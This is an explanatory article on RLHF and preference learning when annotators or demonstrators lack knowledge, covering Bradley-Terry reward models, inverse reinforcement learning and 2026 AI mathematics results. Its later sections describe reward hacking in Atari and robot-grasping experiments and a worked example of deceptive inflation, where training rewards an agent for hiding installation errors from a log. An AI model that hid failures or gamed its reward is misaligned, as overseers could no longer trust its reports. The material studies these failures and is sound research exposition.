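# Preference annotation when annotators do not know the correct behaviour

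## Demonstrations and preference labels, and what each asks of the person

Preference annotation teaches an AI system what people want from it. A person, the annotator, looks at two of the system's outputs and records which is better. Training then pushes the system towards the kind of output that annotators pick. Developers of chatbots, image generators and simulated robots all use this method, mostly for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour but people can recognise it. Its weakness is that annotators sometimes do not know which output is right, and this happens more often as AI systems take on work beyond their supervisors' skill.

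The other common way to teach a system is to show it what to do. A demonstrator steers the robot, plays the game or writes the answer, and the developers record it. They can train the policy (the model under training, seen as a rule that turns situations into behaviour) to copy the recording, which is imitation learning. Or they can infer the demonstrator's goal from the recording and train the policy to pursue it, which is inverse reinforcement learning. Either way, the demonstrator has to know what to do and be able to do it with the machine's body and controls.

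A comparison asks less of annotators than a demonstration, since they only have to recognise the better result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training Hopper, a simulated robot that is little more than one jointed leg, to do backflips. People cannot demonstrate this because their bodies are too different from Hopper's, and the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward formula for it. But people could watch two clips of a second or two each and say which looked more like a backflip. After 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour in total, or about four seconds each, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the movement.

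The researchers gave the backflip labels themselves, so this result is not evidence about hired annotators. It also seems to depend on having enough labels. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) tested the same method with 350 annotations and the goal of doing as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and the method produced one. The later team was promoting a rival method, so they may not have implemented the older one very carefully. The rival method started from a single video of a backflip plus human ratings. Such a video is somewhere between a demonstration and a preference label, because it shows what success looks like but not which joint to push when.

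Recognition is also limited, because a preference label can only reflect what the annotator sees. The standard versions of these robot tasks subtract points for large torques, which strain the motors. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because torque is not visible in a clip, so an annotator can judge the landing well without being able to judge the strain on the motors.

### From a comparison to a trained policy

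The procedure that produced the backflip is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It runs in a loop:

1. The current policy produces two outputs, such as two clips of a robot moving or two answers to the same question.
2. An annotator says which is better. The record of that judgement is a preference label.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the labels collected so far. This is a second neural network, and it gives any output a score.
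4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher, and the adjusted policy supplies the next pairs.

The reward model is needed because a policy may need thousands of hours of practice, more than any annotator can watch. Using one, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did. They asked annotators to compare clips rather than score them because they had found people's comparisons to be much more consistent than their scores. Annotators could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left "unable to compare" answers out of the data.

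To get from labels to scores, the developers need an assumption about how an output's score relates to the annotator's choice. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A and r(B) for the score of output B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%, and if A's score is 3 higher, it is about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates how often one beats the other.

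Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation and infers the scores from the annotators' choices. For each label, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B, so a label for B narrows the gap between the two scores much more than a label for A widens it. Over many labels, the gap settles where it best reproduces how often people chose each output. If 73% of annotators pick A, the gap settles at 1, whatever their reasons were.

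The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself, and Christiano and colleagues had to rescale the scores before training on them. The formula also treats a surprising choice as chance. They further assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability can never go above 95%, however large the gap between scores. This is a sensible allowance for slips of attention, but it doesn't account for systematic error, where annotators repeatedly lean the same wrong way.

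The loop is much the same for language models, except that developers usually begin with demonstrations. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. People then compare answers from the model. During reinforcement learning, developers also penalize the policy for drifting too far from where it started. An ordinary chatbot has therefore learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, and gaps in what people know can affect either.

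### What the person can do

Tasks fall into three groups, depending on what the person can do. If the person can do the task, such as writing a polite refusal or driving alongside another car in a video game, both demonstrations and preference labels work, and the choice between them is mostly about cost. If the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with the backflip, only comparisons are useful. In the third group, the person can neither do the task nor tell whether someone else has done it.

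An annotator who does not know the correct behaviour can still give a preference label, because the procedure only requires choosing between two outputs. There may be an "unable to compare" option, but the annotator has to notice that it applies, and somebody who finds one answer more convincing will probably choose that answer instead.

Where a task falls also depends on how much time annotators get and how much of the behaviour they see. Most of the annotators in the 2017 experiments were contractors who read a sentence or two about the task and then took three to five seconds per pair. This was good enough for most of the Atari games, but on Qbert the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. The game is fairly simple, so a person who could presumably tell good play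 from bad after watching whole matches might not be able to do so from a two-second clip.

An annotator may also lack knowledge of either facts or values. Factual ignorance is not knowing the answer to a question such as whether a proof holds or whether a program will crash on an empty file. More time, a better expert or a computer could in principle supply the answer. Evaluative ignorance can remain even when the annotator knows all the relevant facts. For example, one treatment plan may give a patient better odds of surviving five years, while another involves much less pain. An annotator may have every relevant figure correct and still not know which plan an AI doctor ought to recommend, and further measurement will not settle the question. There may be a fact about what the patient would choose after long enough reflection, but nobody has a record of that choice to check the annotator's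 answer against.

Factual ignorance is by far the easier of the two to study, because an experimenter can take a question with a known answer and hide the answer from the annotator. Nearly all the experiments do this, but real labels often mix the two. Which answer is better may depend both on whether a claim is true and on whether a blunt answer is kinder than a soft one, and the annotator records both judgements with a single click.

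### Seven hundred manuscripts

Tasks beyond anyone's judgement already exist in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* a large batch of new results from an internal model. The batch contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

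Mathematics ought to be the easiest case, because a proof is either right or wrong and checking one is normally easier than finding one. A computer can also verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, but OpenAI supplied Lean versions of only some of the proofs, though many. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave about the same figure at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted in the Infobae article, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the larger part of the batch, which has no Lean check.

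People have to read the part that has not been checked. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He tried to read the paper and could not make sense of it. He told her that if it had reached him as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". He was judging the writing, and the theorem could still be true.

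Checking a result can also take much longer than producing it. OpenAI estimates that an average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Expert review of a major result typically takes months or years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Later that October, OpenAI claimed a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists are holding the proof back until they are convinced it is correct.

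Suppose a developer took two rival proofs of one of the unchecked theorems in this publication and asked an annotator which was better. Hardly anyone alive could answer in an afternoon, let alone in four seconds, simply because they would not know the relevant facts.

The same manuscripts also raise evaluative questions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty in his own area, number theory, and only seven struck him as relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The proof assistant Lean can't determine whether a true theorem was worth proving.

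### Where labels come from in 2026

Labels now come from at least four kinds of source, often mixed within one training run, rather than only from paid contractors who have a few seconds per pair.

Human experts are the obvious choice for hard material, but there are few of them. In 2025, OpenAI tested a model on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students whose problems have known solutions, and three former winners graded the proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said a month earlier about grading such proofs for reinforcement learning: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

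AI judges are cheap and don't get tired. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, another model compares the outputs and the rest of the training loop stays the same. The quality of the labels then depends on the judge's competence. When Lee asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's manuscripts, it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Somebody has to check the proof to find out whether that verdict is right.

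With a written rubric, an expert lists beforehand what a good answer must contain and how many points each item earns, and a less expert person or a model then checks answers against it. This lets a few experts support the grading of many answers, provided they know what belongs in the rubric. For an open research problem, there may be no one who knows this.

Automatic checkers, such as Lean for proofs or a suite of tests for software, come closest to removing the need for an annotator, but a person still has to decide whether they check the right thing. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems. They saw little room for a mismatch in the result on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard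 definition. Hindustan Times reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge did find a mismatch in the company's Navier-Stokes proof from September, where the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. The Lean check therefore did not verify that argument, though Hansen thinks the code does represent a valid solution.

### Testing a method when nobody has the answer

Proposals for helping an annotator who doesn't know the correct behaviour include splitting the task into smaller pieces, giving the annotator an AI assistant, and having two AI systems argue in front of them. These proposals are all hard to test, because nobody can see whether the help worked if nobody knows the right answer.

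Sandwiching is the usual way around this. The experimenters choose a task that experts can do and ordinary people cannot, and a model whose ability lies between the two groups (hence the name). The non-experts try to supervise or use the model with the method under test, without help from the experts. At the end, the experimenters use the experts' answers as ground truth. Suppose non-experts alone are right 55% of the time and experts 90%. If non-experts using the method reach 80%, the method has closed 25 points of the 35-point gap. A fair test should also report how the model does alone, because non-experts who just copied a good model would look like good supervisors.

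In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues withheld each task's real score from the agent, trained it on preference labels alone, and then used the score to measure its performance. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also used the real score to generate flawless artificial labels and compared human labels with them. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the flawless ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better.

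Sandwiching cannot test a method on the problems it is meant for, because it always needs experts who know the correct answer. First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that OpenAI's model attempted in early 2026, still had such experts. Leading experts had written the problems, and at least a couple had been open for years before those experts solved them. Even there, OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. For most of the October manuscripts, there was no existing human solution. A good sandwiching result is a reason to hope that the method would also work on problems like those, but this remains an assumption. With evaluative ignorance, it is doubtful whether any such experts exist.

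Such tests are urgently needed because the policy keeps changing in training while the labels are imperfect. Training raises the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people want. In reward hacking, the policy raises this score by exploiting errors in it, without doing the task any better. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong, the table-tennis video game, in a variant where they collected all the labels at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of what matters in the game, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence over and over.

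Their remedy was to keep collecting labels during training, so that annotators see any odd behaviour the policy develops and can mark it down. This works for Pong because anyone can see that an endless volley scores no points. If the odd behaviour is a subtle gap on page 140 of a proof, the annotator will probably approve it, and the new labels won't correct the reward model's error.

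## What an AI learns from demonstrators who act on mistaken beliefs

Suppose a doctor treats a disease with one of two drugs. She wants her patients to get well, and she believes that drug A cures 80% of them and drug B cures 60%. She has the figures reversed, so A actually cures 60% and B cures 80%. Of her last 100 recorded prescriptions, 88 were for A and 12 were for B, and a hospital wants to train an AI on these records to recommend a drug.

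If the developers use imitation learning, the AI will copy her and prescribe A 88% of the time. Out of 100 new patients it will cure about 62, whereas giving everybody B would cure 80. Training on more of her records would make the copy more exact but wouldn't raise the cure rate.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks better suited to this case, because the AI could keep the doctor's goal and drop her error. If it learns that she wants cures, and it has the true cure rates from a trial, it will prescribe B. Whether it learns her goal depends on what the developers assume about her.

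### The noisily rational demonstrator

To infer a goal from actions, developers need a formula that connects the two. The usual one describes a person who tends to choose well but sometimes slips:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

In the formula P(action) ∝ exp(β × value), P(action) is the probability that the person takes a given action, and the value is how good they expect the result to be. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in value into ratios of probability. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each action's probability is its exp(β × value) divided by the total for all available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the action they think is best. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come to pick that action almost every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*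 (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this formula with α in place of β. When there are only two actions, it is the Bradley-Terry formula with β × value as the score.

Suppose the doctor values a cure at 1 and a failure at 0. The value of each drug to her is then the cure rate she believes it has, 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. With β = 10, she is exp(8 − 6), or about 7.4, times as likely to prescribe A as B, so she prescribes A about 88% of the time, which matches her records.

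Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists have used the same formula for decades but explain the randomness differently. In the economists' version, people always make the best choice, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all of their reasons. For example, the 12 patients who got B may have been allergic to A. Under either explanation, the formula doesn't allow for systematic error like the doctor's.

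The result therefore depends on which cure rates the developers put into the formula. If they assume that the doctor knows the true rates, a doctor who wants cures should prescribe A only 12% of the time. Since she prescribes it 88% of the time, the fitting procedure has to attribute a different goal to her. If the reward can depend only on cures, the best fit gives a cure a value of −1, as if she were trying to keep her patients ill. If the reward can also depend on other things about the drugs, such as price, the procedure can instead give A an extra value equal to 0.4 of a cure.

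With either of these rewards, the AI will prescribe A to everybody and cure 60 patients in 100, slightly fewer than if it had copied the doctor. If a third drug that cures only 5% becomes available, an AI that has learned to value a cure at −1 will switch all the patients to it. An AI that imitated the doctor wouldn't do this, because she never prescribed that drug.

If the developers put in the rates the doctor believes, the fitted value of a cure is 1. The AI then chooses using the true rates, so it prescribes B and cures 80.

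### Inferring the belief along with the goal

Developers seldom know what a demonstrator believes, so they may have to infer both the beliefs and the goal from the demonstrator's behaviour. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that does this for a simulated person walking to a restaurant. In one case, she takes a long route and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route. She may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, or she may just be erratic. The program assigns a probability to each combination of preferences and beliefs, and her walk is evidence of a taste for noodles only in the combinations where she thought the shop was open.

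The doctor's goal and beliefs are tied together in the same way. According to the formula, the logarithm of her odds of choosing A over B equals

β × (value of a cure) × (believed cure rate of A − believed cure rate of B)

Her records fix this product at about 2, but they don't fix the three numbers in it. All of these doctors would leave identical records:

| The doctor | β | Value of a cure | Believed advantage of A |
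|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cures and has the rates backwards | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wants patients to stay ill and knows the true rates | 10 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Wants cures, knows the true rates, and tends to pick the worse drug | −10 | 1 | −0.2 |

A million more records of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Rawat and Rust explain that this is a general problem, because behaviour has fewer free parameters than the goals and beliefs behind it. Economists therefore have to assume some of the goals or beliefs to infer the rest. They often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which they call rational expectations, and this assumption made the doctor look malicious.

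Researchers can also assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues did this for professional tennis in 2025. A server presumably wants to win the game, so where they serve is evidence of how they think each direction affects their chances.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, introduced an algorithm that infers a person's goals in two stages. It first uses tasks whose goals are known to estimate the person's beliefs about how their actions affect the world. It then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goals on new tasks. They tested it on simulated demonstrators who moved around a grid with false beliefs about its rules. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the beliefs were true, learned the wrong rewards, but it learned accurate ones when given the estimated beliefs. An algorithm that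 estimated goals and beliefs together, without any tasks whose goals were known, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage algorithm.

Knowing the goal of one task wasn't enough, because the algorithm could fit the demonstrations with a model in which the person thought every move led straight to the target. The researchers needed demonstrations on several tasks to rule this out.

The researchers also tested the belief-fitting stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players said they understood the task (6.4 on a 7-point scale), but they often crashed, and they played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The fitted beliefs described a slower game than the real one. The researchers then had software replace each key press with the action that would produce the effect the player seemed to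 expect, and the players landed more often and crashed less.

This is decent evidence that people's false beliefs can be systematic and that an algorithm can sometimes recover them. But the study with real people tested assistance with a game, and whether the method learns the right goal was tested only with simulated demonstrators. The models of the players' beliefs also had at most seven adjustable numbers, and a model of a doctor's beliefs about medicine would need far more.

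*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with inattention, a milder problem than false belief. It describes a robot that learns from an initial set of demonstrations and then from extra, targeted ones. People attend to different features of the task in the two sets, so the paper fits a separate β for each feature in each set, while assuming that the person's goal stays the same. If the doctor had overlooked side effects because she was busy, a method like this might keep the AI from concluding that she doesn't care about them. It wouldn't correct her mistaken cure rates, because she is already paying full attention to those.

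### Unlimited data would not be enough

The doctor's records might just be too narrow. They don't show, for example, what she would do after reading a trial that compared the two drugs. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines that developers have unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. They must then extract a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem, and he thinks even this version is far from solved.

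For the doctor, the table would help a lot, because the developers could look up what she would do after reading a large trial in which B did better. If she would switch to B, her old prescriptions probably came from a false belief. If she would keep prescribing A, she might distrust the trial, misunderstand the statistics, be acting out of habit, or think that A has some benefit worth the lost cures. The table wouldn't show which, because it contains all of her behaviour but doesn't label any of it as a mistake. Asking her wouldn't settle it either, because the table already contains her answers to every question, and those answers may be mistaken too.

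Christiano points out that developers can't choose the model here by predictive accuracy, as they normally would, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only gives you a copy of that person. To do better than the doctor, the AI has to discard part of her behaviour, and the model of her mistakes determines which part. Two such models may predict exactly the same prescriptions but classify different ones as errors. Christiano also doesn't expect anyone to write down the right model by hand. He thinks this would be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour, since people are not rational agents with some noise added.

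The restaurant program's conclusions depend heavily on its list of possible mistakes. In another of its cases, the person eats at a doughnut shop on two occasions out of three, but the program still gives a 59% probability that they prefer the vegetarian cafe. It can reach this answer because Evans and colleagues included temptation as a possible mistake. When they left temptation out, the program inferred from the same three meals that the person preferred doughnuts.

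A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests that when a person's preference is unclear, the AI should protect their ability to choose for themselves. This seems sensible when the uncertainty is about values, but in the doctor's case it would leave most of her patients on the worse drug.

### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this problem mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts.

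Without further assumptions, a demonstrator's behaviour doesn't rule out any goal. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore its reward function.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They show that three useless explanations are among the simplest available:

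- The person is perfectly rational, and their reward function R gives 1 point for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else. The doctor simply likes prescribing what she prescribes.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and has the opposite reward function, −R. They always choose the action that scores worst, which comes to the same behaviour.
- The person has no goal. Their reward is always zero and the planner just produces their behaviour.

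None of the three useless explanations can be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits the person's behaviour. Any explanation that fits includes a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function gives a program for that behaviour. A few more lines turn that program into any of the three.

The developers can reverse the correct explanation in the same way. If they reverse the doctor's true reward function, so that cures are bad, and also reverse her planner, so that she pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, her predicted behaviour stays exactly the same and the program is hardly any longer. They therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to cure her patients or harm them.

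The argument has two weak points. Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, so the proof has to assume a "reasonable" language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is more complex than the useless ones. They argue that a real account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about reversed goals is the more worrying of the two results, and it doesn't depend on this conjecture.

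Confusing a person's goals with their mistakes also matters more once the AI can act against that person's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an AI serving an irrational person's preferences would have reason to take control away from them. If the AI is right about this doctor, overruling her cures about 18 more patients in every 100. But an AI that misjudged her mistakes would be just as ready to overrule a doctor who was correct.

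### How much the developers have to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a few "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely, and about what counts as sensible behaviour, might be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data. They point out that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Their theorem applies to people too, so people must already share some such assumptions.

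In the doctor's case, two assumptions rule out every row of the table except the first: doctors want to cure people, and they usually prescribe what they think works best. But if the developers assume this, they have supplied the goal themselves and learn only her beliefs from her records. This is fine in medicine, where everyone knows roughly what doctors are for. It is less helpful when nobody knows how to state the goal, which is when developers most want to infer it.

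People also disagree about what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

Evidence from inside the person's head could replace some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet when she could fold. She might want the money and think her cards are better. Or she might want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and take his confident manner as a sign that he will. If Alice were a computer program, you could check whether the program estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is low. You would still have to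 trust that the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables to check.

Many useful tasks may not need a detailed model of human error. Christiano grants that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh time against things like hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

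Travellers on familiar roads probably have fairly accurate beliefs about them, and may well err in different directions when they are wrong. A narrow task makes the demonstrator's goal easier to guess, but the demonstrator can still have false beliefs. Choosing between two drugs is an even narrower task than choosing a route, and goal inference still fails there if the developers assume that the doctor knows the cure rates.

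### Adding comparisons to demonstrations

Adding a second source of information can also help an AI get past a demonstrator's mistakes. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with preference labels on nine video games. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent, which never saw the game's score, began by imitating these episodes, and the researchers then trained it further by RLHF on up to 6,800 comparisons between short clips.

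The combination beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. The average scores below are from the version with the most labels. In that version, the researchers also automatically labelled the demonstrator's clips as better than the agent's early clips.

| Game | Demonstrator | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 |
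| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim that their agent surpassed the demonstrator in two games, Pong and Enduro, though its average score was also higher in Breakout. In the other six games, its average was well below the demonstrator's. The algorithms date from 2018, so the low scores are weak evidence of what is possible now, but the high scores show that an agent can outperform its demonstrator.

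The demonstrations could hold the agent back where the demonstrator was weak. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on comparisons alone scored about 1,600, against 1,200 with demonstrations. In Breakout, the demonstrator never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, and automatically labelling the demonstrator's play as better, whether or not it was, made the agent worse.

The agent could surpass the demonstrator because the comparisons came from a better-informed source. In most of the experiments, including all those in the table, this was a program with access to the true score. When human contractors labelled the comparisons instead, the results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy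 hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised the agent for dying, which the game itself doesn't do, and the agent became passive.

Comparisons could solve the problem for the hospital's AI if they were about results. Annotators could be shown pairs of patients a month after treatment, one who took A and one who took B, and asked which is in better health. In 56% of pairs, both patients will be cured or neither will. In the rest, the cured patient will be the one who took B about 73% of the time, so the labels will favour B whatever the annotators believe about the drugs. But if the hospital asks the doctor to compare two prescriptions on the day they are written, she will usually pick A, and the developers will again need to work out her beliefs about the drugs to infer her goals from her choice.

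## What a preference label records when the annotator cannot tell which output is right

A doctor who has the cure rates of two drugs reversed will consistently pick drug A, the worse drug, when comparing two prescriptions. A colleague who has never heard of either drug would have to guess and pick A about half the time. Neither doctor knows which drug is better, but their labels affect a reward model very differently.

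### Random and systematic error

Suppose annotators compare two answers to a factual question, and only one answer is right. If 40% of them know the right answer and pick it, and the other 60% guess, the right answer gets 70% of the votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two fitted scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the right answer. If 95% of annotators had picked the right answer, the gap would have been about 2.94. Guessing makes the gap smaller, but the right answer still scores higher, so training pushes the policy towards it.

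This is random error, and more labels reduce its effect. With 10 labels, the wrong answer wins a majority about 5% of the time, and with 100 labels it almost never does. Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random 30% of the labels in a public set of chatbot comparisons, and a small reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

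Suppose the wrong answer has a flaw that most annotators miss, such as a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. The answer looks better researched than the other one, and 60% of annotators prefer it. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the wrong answer. This error is systematic, so collecting more labels makes a wrong majority more likely. The right answer still wins a majority by luck about 17% of the time with 10 labels, but less than 2% of the time with 100.

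Random error can also do damage if it affects some faults more than others. Suppose annotators spot rudeness 95% of the time but factual errors only 70% of the time, because many of them have to guess about the facts. Politeness is then worth 2.94 points to the policy and accuracy only 0.85. This gap reflects how reliably annotators notice each fault as well as how much they mind it. If the points are added together, a polite wrong answer will outscore a rude correct one, even if every annotator would put accuracy first.

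Annotators who don't know the answer look for something they can judge, such as the citation, and probably seldom choose at random. If what they judge misleads most of them in the same direction, their ignorance produces systematic error.

### Training on what the annotator believes happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF learns from annotators who see only part of what happened. The paper distinguishes the state, which is what actually happened, from the observation, which is what the annotator sees. If an AI agent works on someone's computer, the state may include every file it changed, while the observation is just a short log.

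The annotator forms a belief from the observation, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. The total reward from a course of events is its return. The annotator doesn't know the true return, so they use the believed return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by the annotator's probabilities. Lang and colleagues assume that the believed return replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so annotators tend to prefer the output they believe went better.

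Standard RLHF treats the labels as if annotators had seen everything, so the reward model learns the return annotators believe an output earned instead of its true return. Lang and colleagues prove this for unlimited labels, provided that the same state always produces the same observation. Training then favours whatever looks best to the annotator. The same problem affects methods that train a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model.

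*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but the evaluators believed it was grasping the ball and gave positive feedback. They knew what they wanted and could presumably have recognised a real grasp from the side, but the two looked alike from the camera's position, so they gave both positive labels.

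### A log with the errors removed

Lang and colleagues also give a numerical example in which an AI agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package for running computations on that card. The annotator sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA in the normal way, so that any error appears in the log, or it can add an instruction that discards error messages. Working drivers are worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Suppose hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point because the annotator would object to it.

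If the log records working drivers and contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. An annotator who thinks these equally likely will value the log at −2. A log that shows the failure gets −4. The annotator therefore rates the hidden failure 2 points above the open one, although it is 1 point worse.

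Suppose that CUDA fails to install half the time. The agent's three sensible options then have these average returns:

| What the agent does | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF will train it to hide them. With these numbers, the annotator's suspicion prevents this only if they think there is more than a 5 in 6 chance (about 83%) that the agent hid a failure when the log shows no errors.

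Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy's overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with the truly best policy, if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the annotator. In the example, the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition requires only that training favours behaviour that leads annotators to overestimate the result, whether or not the AI intends to deceive anyone.

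A very suspicious annotator causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA fails nine times out of ten, so the agent should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. If the annotator thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, they will value this correct behaviour at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA openly returns −2.5 on average, which the annotator can see from the logs. RLHF will therefore train the agent to try openly, giving up 3.5 points to avoid a silent log.

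The underestimation error is how far the true return exceeds the believed one, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the best policy's. The annotator gets a more accurate picture, but too much true return is lost in providing it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor on what they did last week, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

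Another example can go wrong in both ways. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long, detailed log, which the annotator would rather not read. When a simulated annotator assumed only a 10% chance that no message meant success, the agent learned to produce the log. When the annotator assumed a 90% chance, the agent learned to skip the installation, because it could get most of the credit without risking a visible failure.

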